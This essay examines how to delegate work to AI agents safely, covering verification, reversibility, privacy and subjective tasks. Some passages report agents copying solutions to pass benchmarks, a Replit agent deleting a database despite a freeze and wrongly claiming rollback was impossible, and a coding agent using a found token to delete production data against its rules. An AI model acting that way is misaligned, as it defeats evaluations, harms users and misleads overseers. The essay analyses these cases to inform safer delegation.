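Some models have found answers instead of working them out. In the METR study, several agents found the human programmer's solution on the internet, and METR excluded those attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records. A copied solution may satisfy a delegator who only wants a bug fixed, but passing a test with one is no evidence that the agent can fix a bug that nobody has solved before.

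Cheating also makes an agent's record harder to interpret, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if the evaluator excludes those 15 tasks. For someone who needs the work done properly, 45% is the best guide, unless the agent could have solved some of the 15 honestly.

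The shopkeeper can make cheating harder by keeping some parcels back. METR did not show its agents the tests, so they could hardly write code that worked only on the test cases. Hidden tests become less useful if the agent learns its result and tries again, because each result reveals a little about them. The shopkeeper should therefore use fresh parcels for the final check. Ghanem likewise recommends periodically replacing the flaws used to measure ρ, since anyone who learns what they are can prepare for them.

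### What makes a check more trustworthy?

Ghanem prefers rule-based tools to AI reviewers where suitable ones exist. An analyser can search code for known kinds of mistake, and a fuzzer can feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Neither is built from the model's training data, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same flaws as the model. If half of the flaws in the earlier example were of a kind that an analyser always catches, and the AI reviewer still missed 60% of the rest, the escape rate would fall from 6% to 3%.

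The weakness of these tools is that they check for only some kinds of error. Suppose customers of an online shop can see each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address. A fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect this, because the program doesn't crash. An analyser won't detect it either unless someone has specified who may see which invoice.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it shows only that a program meets its specification. In the best-known example, developers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Ghanem notes that this proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware, the startup code, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions.

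When only an AI can review the work, it helps to use a different model from the one that did it. A weaker reviewer may even be the better choice. Suppose a strong reviewer from the same family as the worker misses 10% of planted flaws and has a ρ of 4. It will miss 40% of the worker's own flaws. A weaker reviewer from another family that misses 25% of planted flaws and has a ρ of 1.2 will miss only 30% of the worker's own flaws.

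An AI reviewer from a different company is not necessarily independent, since companies train their models on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors. But some pairs of models overlap much less than others. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the score for shared failures, which is zero for independent programs, ranged from 0.80 for one pair of models to 2.40 for another. Ghanem would therefore let an AI reviewer's approval justify more autonomy only if its measured ρ is acceptably close to 1.

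Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view may adopt it, and tired reviewers miss more. Ghanem instead bases the case for human involvement on the specification. Suppose a shop allows refunds "within 30 days", and an agent writes a program that counts from the day of purchase. The tests, a formal proof and five other models may all confirm that the program does this correctly. If the shop meant 30 days from delivery, all of these checks used the wrong rule, and only someone with authority over the shop's policy can settle which rule applies.

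Ghanem cites Ron and colleagues' finding that shared failures cluster where the specification is hard or ambiguous. This finding only partly supports the argument. Some agents disagreed with the reference program because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. But the most common mistake was calculating the wrong circle around three points, for a requirement that was hard but not described as ambiguous. A clearer specification might not have prevented that mistake, but a good geometrical test could have caught it.

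Before the work starts, the shopkeeper, who owns the specification, could still write down the correct answers for a few awkward cases, such as a parcel that arrives three weeks late, and turn them into tests. This takes a few minutes and does not require reading any code. If the refund policy changes, the shopkeeper has to update the answers too, or a program that follows the old rule will still pass.

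## What changes when an action cannot be undone?

A shopkeeper who tests a refund program before using it can fix a mistake with a few minutes of programming. If the shopkeeper runs the test only after a month of use, the program has already paid the wrong people, and some of them won't give the money back. The value of a check therefore depends on whether anyone can still undo the damage by the time they find the mistake.

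### Degrees of reversibility

Tomašev and colleagues classify executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. But they define reversibility as a matter of degree, and many actions fall in between. A traveller whose agent cancels the wrong hotel room can often book it again. How fully this undoes the mistake depends on whether the hotel still has a room, how quickly the traveller notices, and how much the price has risen.

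Whether an action can be undone can also depend on who is affected. A landlord who sends an eviction notice to the wrong tenant can withdraw it with one letter the next morning, but by then the tenant may have paid a €1,000 deposit on another flat.

Undoing an action is different from undoing its effects. If an agent deletes a file and someone restores it before anyone needs it, the mistake has no lasting effect. Some email systems can withdraw a message from the recipient's inbox, but a recipient who has read it still knows what it said. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website in seconds and still have 300 orders to honour or cancel. Sometimes the effects are easier to undo than the action. A company that pays an invoice twice may be unable to cancel the second payment, but the supplier can deduct it from the next bill.

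### What a chance of recovery is worth

Suppose a mistake costs L if nobody undoes it, undoing it costs U, and someone manages to undo it with probability r. The average cost of a mistake is then

rU + (1 − r)L.

This average replaces L in the expected-loss rule. The table shows the result for L = €10,000 and U = €50. The last column shows the most a delegator should pay per action to prevent the mistake, assuming the agent makes it 2% of the time.

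| Chance of recovery, r | Average cost of a mistake | Worth paying per action to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | €150 | €3 |
| 0.9 | €1,045 | €21 |
| 0 | €10,000 | €200 |

A mistake costs seven times as much when recovery works 90% of the time (r = 0.9) as when it works 99% of the time (r = 0.99). At r = 0.9, nearly all of the cost comes from the cases where recovery fails, so halving the cost of recovery would save about €22 per mistake, while raising r to 0.95 would save almost €500.

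An undo function helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so r is the chance of noticing in time multiplied by the chance that the undo then works. Suppose an undiscovered mistake has a 30% chance of being noticed each day, and the undo always works until its time limit. With a limit of two days, r is 0.51 and a mistake costs about €4,900 on average. With a limit of seven days, r is 0.92 and the average cost falls to about €870. With a limit of two weeks, it is below €120.

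Work that is hard to check is also hard to reverse, even when it can be undone at first, because errors may not be found in time. Suppose an agent removes duplicate entries from a charity's list of donors and deletes 40 entries that were not duplicates. The charity may not find out until its Christmas appeal, long after its 30-day backups have expired.

The cost of recovery, U, can also be much larger than it first appears, because losses may build up until recovery is complete. If a company loses €200 for every hour its booking system is down, a €50 repair that takes 30 hours costs €6,050 in total.

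### Two deleted databases

Delegators often learn r only when they need to recover something. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, he thought every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

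Lemkin assumed the freeze would stop the agent, and at first he believed the agent's account of the damage. If he had kept believing it, he could have lost the database by giving up on data that was still recoverable. An agent's statement about what is recoverable needs checking like any other result, preferably with the company that stores the data.

Even a successful rollback can lose work the user wanted to keep. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also removes the user's own later edits, any database changes and the conversation with the AI. The loss grows the further back the user goes, from perhaps one paragraph after five minutes to as much as three days' work after three days.

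In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

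PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same volume as the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single request could delete both without confirmation, and that broad permissions let the agent reach beyond the staging environment.

Railway also had a safeguard against mistaken deletions, but it did not cover requests sent through the API, the interface that programs use. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that anyone who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent found an access token on disk and used the API, where deletions took effect immediately and could not be undone.

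Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. But the recovery could not undo the 30 hours that PocketOS's customers had spent without a working system.

In both cases, the agent had instructions that should have prevented the deletion: Lemkin's freeze, and a rule at PocketOS against destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Instructions can make a mistake less likely, but they don't help anyone recover from it. The incidents show that a backup or an undo function can exist and still be out of reach when someone needs it. Two incidents are too few to show how often agents delete live data, and most of the details come from the people and companies involved.

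### Making actions reversible

In response, Replit began separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, improved its rollback, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Railway began applying its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. A delegator should test recovery for every route the agent can use, because it may work for one and not another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, makes the same point about ways of acting in general. A single click may confirm a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to audit, but usually gives the agent more direct power over files and programs.

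The simplest way to make a task more reversible is to ask for a draft. An agent can write 40 letters to suppliers and leave them for a person to send. Most of the work is then reversible, and the delegator only has to supervise the last step.

A delay does something similar for actions the agent carries out itself, but its length should depend on how long mistakes take to notice. Someone may spot a wrong email address within a minute, while a donor record deleted by mistake may go unnoticed for months. Long delays also have drawbacks. A customer who asks a company to erase her medical data does not want it to keep a copy for another year in case the deletion needs to be reversed.

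A backup needs to survive whatever destroys the original. If the original and its backup each have a 1% chance of loss in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If both are on the same volume, the chance is closer to one in 100. An agent with permission to delete both creates the same problem, even if the copies are in different buildings. A backup also can't be relied on much until someone has tried to restore it.

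When an action cannot be undone, the delegator can still limit how many people it affects. Suppose an agent has to email 10,000 customers about a price change. If it starts with 100 of them and waits a day, there may be a 90% chance that someone notices a mistake before the other 9,900 emails go out. A mistake then reaches 10.9% of the customers on average, instead of all of them. If the chance of noticing is only 50%, the average rises to 50.5%.

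Limits set in advance also help, as long as they apply to totals. An agent limited to €20 per refund can still lose €200,000 by issuing 10,000 refunds, so a shop could cap the agent's total refunds at €500 a day. It could also let the agent archive customer records but not erase them.

### When it pays to wait

If an action can't be made reversible, the delegator may still be able to postpone it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that postponing an irreversible decision has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop natural land that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, leaving it alone for now lets them use that knowledge to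 decide whether to build. This gives even someone who is indifferent to risk a reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

Suppose a company pays €25 a month to store old records, and an agent proposes to delete them, which would save €300 over the next year. The company has a 3% chance of needing the records, and losing them would then cost €8,000. The expected loss is €240, so deleting them now has an expected gain of €60. But an audit next month will show whether the company needs them. If the company waits for the audit, it gives up €25 of the saving and deletes the records only if it doesn't need them. The expected gain is then €267 (97% of €275), which is €207 more than from deleting them now.

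This value comes entirely from the audit. If the company expected to learn nothing new from it, waiting would waste €25. If the company could restore deleted records for €50, it should instead delete them now and restore them if the audit shows that it needs them, for an expected gain of about €290.

An agent can often get the information it needs much faster by asking someone. At PocketOS, a short question about what was on the volume could have prevented a 30-hour outage.

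Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If someone is copying a company's customer data, they steal more records with every minute of delay. Ghanem therefore includes both time-criticality and reversibility in the five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an agent should have. The others are consequence, verifiability and exposure to attack. In an emergency, the agent can look for a reversible action that allows more time to decide, such as disconnecting the affected server instead of wiping it.

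### Stop, confirm or accept liability

Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically give a failed part of a task to another agent if the failure can be undone. If the task is both irreversible and highly critical, the system must immediately stop or call a person.

This leaves out failures that are irreversible but trivial, such as a typo in a newsletter that has already gone out. Stopping all work for these would usually do more harm than the error. Automatic reassignment is also risky, because a failure may look reversible when it isn't. Suppose an agent tries to pay a bill and receives no reply from the bank. If the payment went through anyway, a second agent that takes over the task will pay the bill again. The system needs to check what the first agent did before reassigning its work.

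Stopping a half-finished task can itself do damage. If an agent cancels a traveller's flight and then fails to book the new one, stopping leaves the traveller without a flight. It is safer to book the new flight before cancelling the old one. In general, an agent should leave the irreversible step until everything it depends on has succeeded.

Tomašev and colleagues would also require an agent to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. They add that irreversible tasks need "steeper authority gradients", which presumably means that the delegatee should have less power to decide for itself. But they take the term from aviation, where it describes gaps in rank and experience that lead to errors because junior crew members hesitate to speak up. An agent about to delete the wrong database may be the last one able to object, so it should need permission to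 proceed but still be free to question the order.

One proposal for long chains of delegation is to add "liability firebreaks". At points set in advance by contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Suppose someone's assistant passes a holiday request to a travel agent, which hires a third agent to book hotels. Before a non-refundable booking of €2,000, the travel agent would have to accept liability for the booking or stop and ask the traveller.

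A guarantee gives whoever runs the travel agent a reason to check the booking, since they would have to pay for a mistake. But it is worth only as much as they can pay, and it works best for losses that money can replace, such as the €2,000. Compensation can't make a patient's medical record private again after an agent has sent it to her employer.

### Which actions do people want to approve?

The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted to approve one kind of action much more than any other. Twenty of them used the same agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks. After each task, they used 1-to-5 scales to rate the task's success, their trust in the agent, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

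| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out, although its stakes were only moderate. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send it as soon as it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review.

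The study also labels the assignment check as irreversible, yet the students wanted approval least for this task, probably because the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material. The students could verify its answer before submitting anything. This suggests that a delegator should assess the reversibility of each action the agent takes rather than label the whole task.

It is less clear that irreversibility caused the reaction to the email. The email was also the only action visible to anyone besides the student, and a student might dislike an agent writing to a professor even if the student could withdraw the message. An experiment could separate irreversibility from visibility by adding an irreversible action that nobody else sees, such as permanently deleting old notes, and a reversible one that others do see, such as sharing a document through a link the student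 can disable. The email also had the lowest success rating, which could explain some of the fall in trust.

The sample was small, and all the students studied computer science at one university. They did the tasks in the same order, and only one task involved contacting another person. The version of OpenClaw they used sends emails without showing them to the user first, so the students may have been reacting to that design. But they knew the email was going to a test account, and they might have objected more strongly to one that reached a real professor.

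### Intervening just before an irreversible action

Someone who wants to approve an action may not be able to tell whether it is wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors could tell. Agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, emailed customers and adjusted stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before each of these irreversible actions, and before the agent declared the task complete, a supervisor saw the work so far and the next action. It could allow the action or replace it with another, but could intervene only once per task.

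Each supervisor watched 87 recorded attempts without being told which 62 were heading for failure and which 25 for success. To measure an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment when the supervisor intervened, replaced the agent's action, and let the agent continue five times. They then calculated the agent's success rate and subtracted its success rate when it repeated its original action at the same point. This corrects for cases in which the agent would have recovered by itself.

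The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which a model received the whole attempt, along with the information that it had failed, and could choose any step to correct.

| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing attempts (points) | Interventions in 25 successful attempts | Gain from correcting afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | Not tested |
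| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 45.2 |

The supervisors were better at recognising trouble than at fixing it. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing attempts, but the agent's success rate rose by only 31 to 46 percentage points. A delegator who mainly wants to prevent irreversible harm might be satisfied with a supervisor that stops the agent and calls a person, but Canale and Soulis did not test that arrangement. Needless interventions did almost no damage, because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

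A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at correcting failures afterwards but had the smallest gain as a live supervisor. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing attempts made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them, so this may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, a delegator should test a potential supervisor on live work as well as on its explanations of past failures.

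These results come from small AI models working in one simulated business, and one model accounted for 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also selected tasks on which the agent failed repeatedly, so the gains may not carry over to tasks it fails only occasionally.

The live supervisors could intervene only before irreversible actions, so the experiment can't show whether those are the best places. One result suggests they are good places to check. When GPT-6.1 Sol could correct any step of a failed attempt, it chose a step just before an irreversible action in 90% of its valid answers, although such steps made up only about a quarter of the work.

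## How much must the delegatee know, and what may it see?

Pausing before an irreversible action helps only if someone involved knows enough to recognise a mistake. An agent that schedules a patient's operation for the week of her daughter's wedding may have followed every instruction it received. Access to her email would have let it avoid the clash, but it could also have let it mention the operation to the wedding caterer. A task's contextuality covers both how much background the task requires and how sensitive that background is.

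### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose a patient with a heart condition asks an AI assistant to book a check-up with a cardiologist. The assistant can read her email, calendar and medical letters, but each part of the job needs very few of the facts in them.

| Sub-task | Facts it needs | Suitable delegatee |
|---|---|---|
| List cardiologists nearby | The specialty and the district | Any cheap agent |
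| Check which of them take her insurance | The name of her insurance plan | Any cheap agent |
| Decide how soon she should go | Her symptoms and her doctor's letter | The patient or her doctor |
| Find times that suit her | When she is free, but not what she does the rest of the time | The assistant |
| Make the booking | Her name, date of birth, phone number, insurance number and reason for the visit | The assistant |

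Tomašev and colleagues argue that a delegator can more easily separate context-free tasks and give them to less trusted agents, while tasks that need a lot of context expose more private information. Suppose a leak of the patient's medical details would cost her €1,000. A cheap agent charges €0.50 for the whole job but has a 2% chance of leaking them, so its average cost to her is €20.50. The assistant charges €5 and has a 0.1% chance, so its average cost is €6. If the cheap agent does the two searches for €0.30 without seeing anything medical, and the assistant does its remaining parts for €2, the average cost is €3.30, including €1 for the risk that the assistant leaks the details. Splitting the task is worthwhile if separating the medical facts costs less than the €2.70 it saves.

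The split protects her only as long as nobody combines the facts. A search for cardiologists in one district reveals little about anybody, but a company that runs several of these agents could match the search to the name on the booking.

The search may also depend on personal information. If the patient can't climb stairs, the assistant can ask for clinics with step-free access without explaining why. A requirement is usually less sensitive than the facts behind it, so the assistant can often pass on the requirement alone.

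### Limiting access and checking work unseen

Leaving facts out of a request achieves little if the delegatee inherits access to the mailbox that contains them. The assistant therefore has to narrow the permissions it passes on, which Tomašev and colleagues call "privilege attenuation". If the assistant hands the scheduling to another agent, it might let that agent see which hours are free, but not read the titles of the patient's appointments or change the appointments themselves.

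They would also restrict which permissions an agent may grant. An agent that is good at reading calendars may be a poor judge of other agents, so it might have to consult an outside verifier before sharing its access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews two common technical standards, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. It concludes that both make it easier for systems to work together but do not establish that the delegation is trustworthy.

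Withholding data also protects against deception, because an agent can't be tricked into revealing what it never received. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that guards against malicious apps by giving an agent only the data relevant to its task.

Sometimes the delegator is the one who may not see the data. Suppose a health insurer pays a hospital's agent to sort 3,000 referral letters by urgency, and wants to know how the work is going. Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways to find out:

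- A trusted service reads the agent's log and sends the insurer a signed statement without names, such as "2,100 of 3,000 letters sorted". The service charges a fee, and it still sees everything.
- The agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, the kind that could hide the salaries in the payroll example. The insurer can check it almost instantly, but the agent needs extra computing power to produce it.
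- With homomorphic encryption, the agent runs an agreed check on encrypted data, and only the insurer can decrypt the result. This also takes a lot of extra computation.

A proof works for a fixed rule, such as "mark every letter that mentions chest pain as urgent", but not for a judgement about an oddly worded letter. An anonymous statement can also reveal too much if it covers few people. For example, if only one patient was referred on Tuesday, a report of Tuesday's results reveals hers.

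### How a chain of agents loses the purpose

Removing facts at each handover protects the patient, but it can also remove the reason for the task. Suppose she wants a heart tracing before she flies on 20 March. She asks her assistant for a check-up before the trip. The assistant asks a booking agent for a cardiology appointment by 19 March, and the booking agent asks the clinic's scheduling agent for any free slot by that date. The scheduling agent books a telephone consultation, where the clinic can't do a tracing. Each agent did what it was asked, and no request broke a safety rule.

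A requirement is more likely to be lost in a long chain of delegation. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving it, it survives three handovers only 73% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the delegator, because a more capable agent may wrongly assume that the delegatee shares its knowledge and leave the request vague.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. If the scheduling agent did this, it would ask the booking agent whether a telephone call would be enough. The booking agent doesn't know, so it should pass the question up the chain instead of guessing.

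Another remedy is to send the patient's original words to every agent, but this would reveal her travel plans to the clinic's software and information about her heart to the booking agent. The assistant could instead attach a less revealing statement of the purpose, such as "in person, with a heart tracing, by 19 March". It could also ask the last agent to repeat the appointment details before confirming it.

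### Work that depends on unwritten knowledge

An agent can ask about an ambiguity only if it notices one. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding task that depended on an unwritten agreement between two parts of a program. The agreement appeared neither in the request nor in the code the agent could read. Nothing the agent could see suggested that anything was missing, so it confidently submitted a well-formed solution, which failed every test.

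*Era by Eon* (2026) found something similar with company records. Two of its questions required an agent to work out which of several records the company relied on. For one, it had to notice that only one proposal had a price guarantee covering the date of signing. Twelve agents answered these two questions correctly only once in 72 runs combined. The four strongest agents looked up less information for these questions than for any others and never declined to answer. They seem to have found a plausible figure in the obvious record and stopped. The benchmark had only eight questions of this kind, but the agents had done well on questions that needed only calculation.

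Even when an agent could discover an unstated requirement by looking around, it often doesn't. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests with such requirements, including privacy limits and accessibility needs. The best model successfully handled 48.3% of the requests.

The best-known evidence from real work is a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor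 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues identify unwritten knowledge of the project as one of five likely causes. One developer said that, unlike the model, he knew what data the code would handle and therefore which odd-looking line had to stay to support older versions. Developers also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and several found AI most helpful for unfamiliar tasks, such as writing a type of test they had never written before. This suggests that delegators should keep the work they know well and delegate the work they would have to look up, although they are also less able to check unfamiliar work.

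The trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing context. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and had to clean up many of those. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more).

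METR considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the effect, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In a separate survey in May, people told METR (2026) that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and by a factor of 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that such answers are too high, and the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI helped them.

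The follow-up therefore weakens the claim that AI slows experts down, but it doesn't show that unwritten knowledge no longer matters. Newer models may save enough time elsewhere to make up for lacking it.

### Do agents disclose only what suits the setting?

Research on disclosure mostly uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity". As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient's heart condition is appropriate in a letter to her cardiologist but not in one to her employer. To decide what it may disclose, an agent therefore has to consider who is receiving the information and for what purpose, not just check a list of secret facts.

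*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies. Each agent could see a user's messages, calendar, and shopping and to-do lists. For each request, the agent's message had to include some items and leave out others. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of cases.

How well a model did the task did not reliably predict whether it would leak information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of cases but leaked in 98.3% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 14.0%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of cases overall, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

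*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer test, with 936 tasks across 11 applications. Each task was designed so that an agent could complete it without disclosing anything protected. Leakage still ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The software running the model also affected leakage, with Claude Opus 5 leaking in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

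The agents protected information that looks secret much better than information that is sensitive only in some settings. They leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. An assistant like the patient's might protect her insurance number but tell her employer about the appointment.

When each agent repeated every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, it rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. If every task had the same chance of a leak on every run, the share would have reached about 86%. The leaks must therefore cluster in certain tasks, so a delegator can learn a lot about whether a recurring task is likely to leak by first running it with invented data.

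These rates do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because both studies selected tasks on which other agents had leaked, and Guo and colleagues did not give the tested agents the privacy rules. Some of the leaks are also debatable. In one case from Goel and Gurevych, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send a colleague the remaining items. The model sent all 12, including the ones about the vet and the plumber. Someone could fairly read the request that way, so this is partly a failure to ask what the user meant.

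Goel and Gurevych gave three models a simple instruction to name, before writing, the recipient and what that person should know. Average leakage on attempted requests fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages with everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Training can also help. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on only about 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks.

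Using a separate model to remove sensitive items from finished messages, without telling it the task, worked much less well. It cut leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but it also deleted information the recipient needed, so the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. An agent needs some background about the task even to decide what to leave out.

### Would more memory solve the problem?

A delegator still needs to consider what each task requires, rather than give a trusted agent everything, even though models can now read much more text at once than they could a few years ago and many agents remember earlier conversations.

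More memory helps with missing background if somebody has written it down. An agent that has read ten years of a project's discussions may find out why an odd line of code has to stay, but it can't look up an agreement that nobody recorded. In *Era by Eon*, being able to run code made it easy for the agents to read many records but did not help them work out which ones to trust.

More memory also gives an agent more to leak. Suppose each unsuitable item in view has a 1% chance of ending up in a message, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five such items and 87% with 200. Real agents don't choose items at random, but Goel and Gurevych's results also suggest that the amount of mixed content was a bigger problem than the layout. Agents leaked about as often when they read a text description of the screen as when they also saw a picture of it, though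 this comparison used only 12 to 22 completed runs for each agent and condition.

In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of AI agents in company settings, models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.40). Goel and Gurevych's instructions increased the sharing of necessary information and reduced leaks, so the trade-off isn't fixed. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat private details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose them.

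Memory can support privacy if it stores the user's wishes, such as never to discuss her health with colleagues. But Zhu and Cai warn against treating a remembered permission as a lasting one. An assistant that was allowed to send the patient's medical letters to one clinic in March does not therefore have permission to send them to another clinic in June.

A delegator can get much of the benefit of memory by keeping separate stores for separate parts of life and opening only the one a task needs. The patient's assistant could use her medical file when writing to the clinic but not when writing to her employer, who needs to know only that she will be away on Thursday morning.

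## Who should judge when success is a matter of preference?

Only the user can say whether she liked last night's restaurant, even if her assistant remembers every one she has enjoyed. Tomašev and colleagues argue that highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, typically need a "Human-as-Value-Specifier", a person who states what counts as good and revises that standard over repeated drafts. An objective task can have a stricter contract, which the work either passes or fails.

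### Taste, expert judgement and forecasts

People often call a task subjective when it is merely hard to judge. It helps to ask what would settle whether the work is good.

| Task | What settles it | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Design a logo for a bakery | The owner's taste | The owner comments on drafts |
| Grade a school essay | The judgement of examiners, who may reasonably disagree | A scoring guide and more than one examiner |
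| Forecast next year's flour price | The price next year | A record of past forecasts |

Everyone will know the price of flour in a year, so the forecast is not subjective, however much experts argue about it. Until then, the baker can look at the forecaster's record. If the forecaster has given a 70% chance of a price rise 100 times, the price should have risen in about 70 of those cases. Asking for new drafts until she likes one would only make the forecast worse.

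Many tasks involve both preference and fact. Whether the logo is legible on a paper bag and whether it brings in customers are both questions of fact, though the second is harder to answer. If the owner cares only about customers, she should try two logos in different weeks and compare sales instead of relying on her taste.

### Why comments work better than a verdict

Suppose a logo has five features with two options each, such as warm or cool colours, and the owner would accept only one of the 32 combinations. If she only accepts or rejects each draft, the designer needs 16.5 drafts on average. If she points out which features are wrong, the second draft will be right. A pass-or-fail contract works badly for matters of taste because the designer learns so little from a rejection about what to change.

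This example assumes that the owner knows what she wants, but people often find out by looking. She may ask for a loaf of bread in the logo, then change her mind when she notices that three other bakeries on her street have one. The first drafts should therefore differ widely, and the agent should write down her criteria after each round so that she can correct them.

An AI agent can produce drafts almost for free, but the owner still has to look at them. Suppose her ratings of random logos are spread evenly between 0 and 100. On average, the best of 4 logos will score 80, the best of 9 will score 90, and the best of 19 will score 95. Once she has rated 9 logos, rating ten more would raise the best score by only 5 points on average, so commenting on the best one is probably a better use of her time.

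If the designer earns nothing until the owner accepts a logo, the designer bears the whole cost of the owner's changes of mind. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the delegatee as well as the delegator, by compensating cancelled work and allowing renegotiation. For a logo, this could mean a fee for each round of revisions and a maximum number of rounds.

### What splitting can lose

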